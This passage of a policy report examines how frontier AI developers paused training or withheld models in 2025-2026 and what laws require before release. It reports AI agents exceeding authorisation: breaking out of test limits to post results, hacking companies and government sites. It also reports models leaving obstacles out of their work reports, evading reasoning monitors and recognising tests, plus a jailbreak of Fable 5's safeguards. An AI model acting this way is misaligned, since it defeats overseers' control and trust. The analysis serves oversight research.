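The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was a better test. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says members of the safety team warned Amodei just before the launch that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed.

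After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful. This case has most of what a gate needs. Anthropic had a written policy for what to do if the model had reached the next level, which could have included deliberately weakening it or postponing it further. It also held the model back even though nobody had been hurt and rivals were not slowing down. But the delay lasted only a week and the test results were favourable, so we don't know what Anthropic would have done if they had been bad.

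### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI stopped using one of its models inside the company before the summer's public crisis. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it got around the limits of its test environment to publicly post results that staff had told it to share only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that existing tests had not revealed this kind of failure.

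OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Staff tested the monitor by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

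The pause could not make the model's results private again. The model had posted an improvement to a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries credited the idea, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a post in which OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its standards. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The run restarted ten days later.

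That hold was a gate during training, and OpenAI both supplied the evidence and made the decision. It wrote the requirements for restarting only after the break-in, so they didn't exist when training began. OpenAI has not published how much computing capacity sat idle or what else the chips were used for, so it is also unknown how much computing the hold wasted.

On 30 July, after staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September,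 but some high-risk environments stayed closed until someone had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring.

Reopening the environments one at a time is more useful than a fixed pause because dangerous environments stay closed while harmless training continues, which also makes the pause less disruptive. But while the outside evaluations were stopped, outsiders learned less about models that Anthropic was still developing.

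### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI has said little about how the pause ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause therefore lasted at most about eight weeks, and perhaps much less, since Bloomberg also calls it brief.

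In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't say when it ended, what evidence satisfied the company or how large the cost was. Cutting off internet access is at least a safeguard that outsiders can understand, and it fits the problem. It may be temporary, though, because a model that will browse the web for customers has to learn to do so.

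On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was not happy with how well it stayed within its authorisation or told users what it had done. Staff had raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press. The gate held at the usual point, just before general release.

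OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later. Reuters had reported that GPT-6.1 was due in October, so customers got a better Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned. In the meantime they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

It is not entirely clear what had changed by November. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new system card, in which OpenAI says that it applied its strongest safeguards yet, and that it tightened the model's refusals after finding that the model had become easier to trick. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

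OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 on a closely related measure. OpenAI may still have kept to its standard, since GPT-6.2 could be much better than GPT-6.1 and still fall short of GPT-6, and it may have improved a lot at staying within its authorisation. Judging this gate requires a comparison with GPT-6.1, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, the last model customers had. If OpenAI had published a minimum score in September, anyone could have checked in November whether GPT-6.2 met it.

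thezvi also notes that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests, and argues that similar scores on older tests may therefore hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released publicly after rating it High for AI self-improvement. So the model that replaced a withheld one was in some respects more dangerous than any before it, with stronger safeguards around it.

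### Anthropic's autumn delays, and Meta's

On 30 November, Amodei described three delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

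In the third delay, Anthropic pushed back the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Johnson instead applies the six weeks to the release of the latest model. Together, the delays cover gates before pretraining, internal deployment and general release.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision on pretraining. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to better protect its weights and improve alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has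 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay.

This is the earliest gate any of these companies is known to have held in 2026, and the only one that stopped a model before it had weights to steal. Its weakness is the standard for passing it, since the reports of Amodei's essay give no measure of what progress would satisfy Anthropic. He says the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. His pause on releases is also limited, because he writes of pushing back "some model launches", and Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months.

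Meta's delay is the least well documented. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a security test, which Meta blamed on an error in setting up the test. Zuckerberg's statement alone doesn't show which gate held, what evidence Meta wanted, who made the decision or whether the delay was connected to the hack.

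### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main cases, leaving out Meta's because so little is known about it.

| Case | What happened | Had a visible incident come first? | Was there a written rule? | Were rivals slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Tested on users without approval | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Passed after rushed tests | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Held for almost a week | No | Yes | No |
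| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Released after the rule had changed | No | Yes, later replaced | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Released under a disputed reading | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Held for two weeks, the largest run for longer | Yes | Only in part | Anthropic was |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Held for up to about eight weeks | Yes | Condition set when the pause began | Anthropic had paused in summer |
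| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Withheld, replaced after 50 days | Yes | An internal bar | Anthropic had paused in summer |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 2026 | Postponed by at least six weeks | Several in summer, none the stated cause | No rule required it | OpenAI had paused in autumn |

The clearest difference between the gates that held and those that were bypassed is whether a visible incident came first. Every long hold came after the summer's break-ins, and the one clear exception to the pattern, the hold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lasted less than a week. An incident gives the safety team evidence that managers can't dismiss as a test artefact, and it makes carrying on look reckless to customers, investors and governments.

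It matters that the incident was public. If pauses depend on public alarm, a developer that says nothing faces less pressure than one that reports promptly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, so outsiders could not pressure Google over it for four months.

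Whether a company had a written rule is a much weaker guide to whether its gate held, and if anything, companies with written rules bypassed their gates more often. This is partly because of how we sort the cases, since a company can't be accused of bypassing a rule it never had. But the India, GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex cases also show that a rule can fail under pressure when the company can skip the reviewer, shorten the test or choose how to interpret the rule. The autumn pauses didn't require a rule, because managers were worried enough to pause without one.

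Rivals were slowing in most of the 2026 cases, and Altman and Amodei were both calling for the industry to slow down. This must have made it easier to pause, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which alarmed both companies. A company has less to fear from pausing when it can see a rival doing the same, but it can't see much of what its rivals do. Altman and Brockman complain in their essay that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers meet comparable standards.

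Whether a company had another model to sell explains less here than the weapons programmes would suggest. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell while it fixed GPT-6.1, but it also had GPT-4 Turbo to sell while it tested GPT-4o. Almost every developer in the table had an older product that customers could go on using, which made a delay less costly but did not ensure that the developer would choose one.

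The August and September pauses were closer to emergency stops than to gates. The company stopped work because the behaviour had already caused trouble, and no planned review had caught it first. The cases of GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are better evidence about gates, because in both, someone at a planned decision point judged that a model wasn't ready, or might not be.

### Are the pauses publicity?

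A sceptic can point to the timing of the summer pauses, which came while OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock-market listings (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, at a time when it badly needed to show restraint. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

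The delay didn't seem to hurt Anthropic financially, either. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, adding some $90 billion to a valuation of about $1.3 trillion. If the delay makes the next model arrive six weeks later, and each week costs the $130 million in sales assumed in the previous section, the total loss would be $780 million, less than 1% of that gain.

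That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a newly listed stock moves a lot from day to day and investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay or in the news. They may also have feared a longer pause. But it counts against the idea that investors always punish caution, which is one of the main excuses for not pausing. If investors reward a six-week delay, a company can delay for selfish reasons and its safety team still gets the six weeks.

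The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as publicity, because they took a hundred people away from building models to work on securing them, a loss their old teams will notice. GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to dismiss, because OpenAI withheld a finished product from paying customers and admitted that the problem was with the product itself.

The stronger objection is that these holds were short. None is known to have lasted more than about eight weeks, and each ended when the company itself was satisfied, so we can learn little from them about a gate that would need to stay shut for a year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who thinks length is the wrong measure and that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. By that test, a two-week pause can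 be a success, but only if someone can say what the standard was.

Axios adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. It also reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems. Jain, who held that post by late September, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so someone was still responsible for the gate. The departures do show how much a voluntary gate depends on who holds the job.

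In Anthropic's defense, Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. thezvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways outsiders can't see. He adds that companies may deliver less than they promise. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have let evaluators into their offices but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

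The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training for weeks, withhold a finished model and stay in business, which was in doubt before 2026. The company chose each pause itself, and nobody outside could have prolonged it, whereas the government had a part in the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's decision in January will be a useful test because the company will have no new model awaiting release and no stated incident to respond to. If it publishes what it checked and what result would have kept the chips idle, outsiders will be able to judge the decision itself as well as the company's intentions.

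## What do laws require before a model is trained, used or released?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model. As of December 2026, most of the rules require the developer to write a document and either publish it or send it to an official. A few officials can stop a model, but mainly after customers have it.

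A duty to publish leaves the launch decision to the company, unlike a power to refuse. Suppose again that Heron completes seven hacking tasks out of twenty, when the company's own limit is two. Under a duty to publish, the company can report the seven, explain why it considers the risk acceptable and launch Heron the same day. It breaks the law only if the report is late, incomplete or false. Under a power to refuse, an official reads the same report, and the company cannot launch Heron if she refuses.

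Publication still has some effect. A manager who must report a bad test result may decide to fix the model first, and the report gives courts, customers and journalists something to check. But the company makes the decision, under the commercial pressure described earlier.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that a model will pass it. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the notice can be due before pretraining starts, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

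The Act also requires the developer to test such a model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

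Companies that sign the code run light, mostly automated tests throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in a written framework. The code suggests basing these points on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, or what tools the model can use. A company could set trigger points at the start of internal use and when the model begins work on its successor, but it could also omit both if it can justify the points it does choose. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any of its current models.

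The full assessment has to come before the model goes on the European market. The main deadlines are:

- The developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before market placement.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation.
- A Model Report, with the test results and the reasons for going ahead, is due by the time the model reaches the market.

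The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Model Report as due before release, but the code lets a developer deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report. The AI Office may therefore receive the full evidence three weeks after release.

Even a report submitted on time doesn't delay a launch. The code's signatories promise to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. Their frameworks must describe whether governments have any influence on that decision, and a company may answer that they have none.

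Signing the code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that signatories comply, whereas Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be true if the Commission can set aside the presumption in a particular case.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $60 billion could owe $1.8 billion.

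These powers are strong, but the Commission needs staff to use them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. A small unit reading hundreds of reports would have little time to test models itself.

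The EU AI Act is weakest on internal use. It largely does not regulate a model that a company keeps for its own engineers and never puts on the European market. If such a model helped build one that the company sells, the Commission could ask about that contribution only as part of supervising the second model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law that deals directly with internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

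Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

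A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Because the schedule follows the calendar, a developer can start using a powerful new model internally the day after it sends a summary.

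The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The law treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they have it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company would therefore find it hard to delay the report by calling a public launch "experimental", the label Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

SB 53 lets California enforce a company's own promises. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework, which is what the Midas Project alleged in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so California can punish a company for breaking a pledge to pause unless the company withdraws the pledge first. The fine is also small compared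 with the revenue from a launch. If Heron earned an extra $60 million a week, as in the earlier example, it would earn enough to pay a $1 million fine in less than three hours.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and the final version doesn't contain the ban. Officials might have struggled to define "unreasonable" before anyone had been hurt, but without the ban New York, like California, has no legal standard that a model must meet.

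New York's final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Faster reporting helps the state respond to an incident, but by then a pre-release gate has failed or there was none.

Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, which a regulator reading a transparency report can't easily do. Timing is again the weakness. If the audit is each March, and a company starts using a model in April and releases it in August, the auditor will examine those decisions seven months after the release.

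California's 2026 auditing measures cover the registration of AI auditors (AB 1405) and independent organisations that verify developers' safety work (SB 813). Both address a real problem, because an audit is worth little if the company can choose a friendly or unqualified auditor. But registering auditors doesn't require developers to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

### The 30-day federal review

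President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show their strongest models to the federal government early. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

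The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports, including an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), often described them as a month before public release. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that public release typically comes after release to partners, so the public may get the model more than 30 days after the government does. If Heron went to trusted partners on 1 July and to everyone on 30 August, the government could get it from 1 June, 90 days before the public.

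Outsiders rarely get to see a model this early, but 30 days is a maximum with no minimum, and the developer can decline to take part. The order also specifies no result that would prevent a model's release, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

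The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to the president asking him to publish the resulting framework. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score well on them or an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as how many days the government normally takes and who reads the results.

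### How the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order on voluntary review, the administration showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

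Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW, so it applied to internal use as well as release.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was especially dangerous, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

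Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

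The legal basis was export control, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

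It is doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the regulations don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

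A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but it was no less effective in the meantime because Anthropic complied at once.

The suspension worked like a decision gate in that the department made the decision and both models stayed off by default until it allowed them back. But the department had not announced in advance what would trigger a suspension, or published a standard for restoring the models. Anthropic knew which technique it had to block, but other developers can't learn from the case what would get their own models suspended. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and asked for rules that apply equally to every developer.

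The administration handled OpenAI differently, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In principle, a company can refuse a request, but it may not feel free to do so when the government has just forced a competitor's model offline.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with Trump. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

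Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. These commitments go further than the June order, under which the government sees a model only shortly before others get it.

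The Accord sets no deadlines, however, so a company could comply fully even if its auditor's report arrived after launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The Accord requires the board committee only to oversee the work and ensure that problems are fixed, but a company could make the committee a real decision-maker by giving it the power to delay a release.

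### Britain, China and the new Congress

The United Kingdom has no law requiring a safety test before a frontier model is released. Its AI Security Institute tests models before launch by agreement with developers, who can therefore also decide how much time to allow for testing.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard set pass marks, including acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. These rules were written mainly to control content, such as political speech, so a model that is very good at breaking into networks could still pass. They also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

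In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what any AI legislation would look like. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict. Until Congress acts, state laws remain the main binding rules for American developers.

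### Heron's path through the rules

Suppose a large Californian company builds Heron on the schedule used earlier, sells it in the United States and Europe, and has signed the European code. Assume the rules of December 2026 don't change.

On 4 January 2027, the company decides to pretrain Heron, knowing the model will pass the European threshold. The company must notify the Commission by 18 January and confirm its framework within four weeks of that notice, so by 15 February at the latest. Pretraining can begin on 5 January. Neither California nor Washington requires notice of the run.

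Reinforcement learning starts in April. The company runs whatever light tests it has scheduled in its framework and decides for itself how to respond to the results.

Engineers begin using Heron on 1 June. The company sent California its last summary of internal risks on 31 May, so the next one isn't due until the end of August. In the meantime, Heron writes training code for its successor, Osprey, whose pretraining begins in July. The company has to notify the Commission about Osprey as a new model, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to use Heron to build it.

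On 1 July, a few paying American customers get access to Heron. The company must publish its California transparency report by that day because these customers are using the model rather than evaluating it. The company may or may not have offered the federal government access in June.

General release follows on 30 August in both Europe and the United States. The Model Report is due that day, or by 20 September if the AI Office accepts a delay. The next Illinois audit may come months later.

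The company has not needed outside permission at any point before 30 August. It has had to notify officials about Heron several times, first before most of the training was done. But the Commission can order Heron's withdrawal only once Heron is on the European market, and by then Osprey has been in training for weeks.

The table sets out the rules by the gates they touch.

| Rule | Gate it touches | What it calls for | When | Who can stop a model |
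|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly general release | Notice, tests, risk reduction | Notice within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the threshold | The Commission, once the model is on the market |
| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | Training; general release | Light tests, a full assessment, a Model Report | Light tests when the developer chooses; assessment before market placement; report by then, or up to 15 business days later | The developer; the Commission under the Act |
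| California SB 53 | Internal use; release | Published framework and report; summaries of internal risk | Report by release; summaries every three months or on another schedule | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly release | Published safety information; incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | No single gate | Audits | Yearly | The developer |
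| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | None directly | Registration of auditors; independent verification | Not tied to a training run | The developer |
| June 2026 executive order | Limited access | Voluntary government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | The developer |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment | Voluntary monitoring and outside assessment | No deadline | The developer |
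| Export-control order on Fable 5 | After release; also foreign staff's use | A licence | Immediately | The Commerce Department, on uncertain authority |
| China's 2023 rules | Public release | Security assessment and registration | Before launch | Chinese regulators |

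## What would make a gate binding?

A gate binds a company when the company can't get past it just by changing its mind. In the last section, Heron's developer could decide on its own to train, use and launch the model, as long as it filed the right documents. Several proposals would limit that freedom. A developer might have to argue in writing that a training run is safe before continuing it, or let outsiders watch the work from inside the company. A regulator might get the power to refuse permission, or the industry might agree not to train models beyond a measured level of capability.

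### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, a day after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers first try to keep the model from learning to cheat, by cleaning the training tasks and penalising the model if it exploits a flaw in its test environment. Developers would also contain the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and test the sandbox by having checkpoints from frontier runs try to break out. A live monitor would watch for misbehaviour, alert someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

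That pause is a stronger default than OpenAI's thirty-minute rule because the run stops without anyone having to act. OpenAI also recommends keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can edit later. It wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set a rate that would block further progress.

A safety case would turn these safeguards into a gate. For Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, it might work like this:

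1. The training team makes a claim that someone could prove wrong, for example that no agent will reach an outside network without the monitor stopping it within five minutes.
2. The team attaches its evidence, such as the results of a thousand attempted break-outs.
3. A reviewer with no part in Heron looks for gaps in the argument.
4. The head of security approves the run up to a fixed limit, say ten million practice attempts at tasks.
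5. The run stops at that limit, or as soon as the monitor records something the argument had ruled out. The team then needs a new case.

The argument has to cover how the safeguards fail together. Suppose Heron tries to break out in one practice attempt out of 10,000, or 1,000 times in the whole run. If the sandbox stops 99% of these tries, ten get through, and if the monitor catches 95% of those, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 0.5. But the tries that get past the sandbox are probably the cleverest. If the monitor misses half of them, the expected number rises to five, even though each safeguard did just as well when the team tested it alone.

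This kind of gate makes it harder for a developer to go ahead when evidence is missing. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to persuade a reviewer that its indirect tests of autonomy were good enough, instead of deciding that for itself.

It is doubtful whether anyone can yet write a sound safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI alignment researchers' safety cases depart significantly from the basic methods of safety engineering in older industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

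Karnofsky (2024) replies to this kind of criticism in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. He suggests that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This argument supports starting to write safety cases now, but it gives little reason to trust one when a mistake could be catastrophic.

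OpenAI announced in November that it had introduced safety cases. It also wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. So the company writes the case, judges it and decides how much review it gets. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

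### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check that a company follows its stated safety practices and would report incidents. They would also help assess both the company's training process and its finished models.

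Suppose an evaluator at Heron's developer reads the access logs on a Tuesday and sees that three engineers have run a locked checkpoint. She asks the head of security to explain. If she doesn't get a good answer by Wednesday, she goes to a committee of the board, and if the committee does nothing, she tells a regulator by Friday. Before she finds anything, her contract has to set out these steps and protect her from losing access for taking them. Otherwise she would have to negotiate these terms with the people she is complaining about.

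An evaluator like this would make it much harder to skip a reviewer quietly. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, the public found out more than a year later, from a former employee. The evaluator could also see which rules the staff follow. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and follow a different one in practice.

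Internal auditors, employees who check whether colleagues followed the rules, can do some of the same work. They should report to the board rather than to the managers whose launch they might delay. A company has less reason to hide trade secrets from its own auditors, but it controls their pay and promotion.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, described earlier, are the best evidence so far about embedded evaluators. METR had enough access to estimate how fast unreleased models were improving, which nobody outside the company could have done. Anthropic announced within days that it had met its automated-research threshold, so the assessment may have influenced the company, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. But METR was measuring the pace of research, not reviewing a model at a gate, and nobody has yet seen an embedded evaluator try to stop a launch.

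Payment is a difficulty too. Working unpaid protected METR's independence, but that arrangement is hard to extend to a whole industry. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to please the developer.

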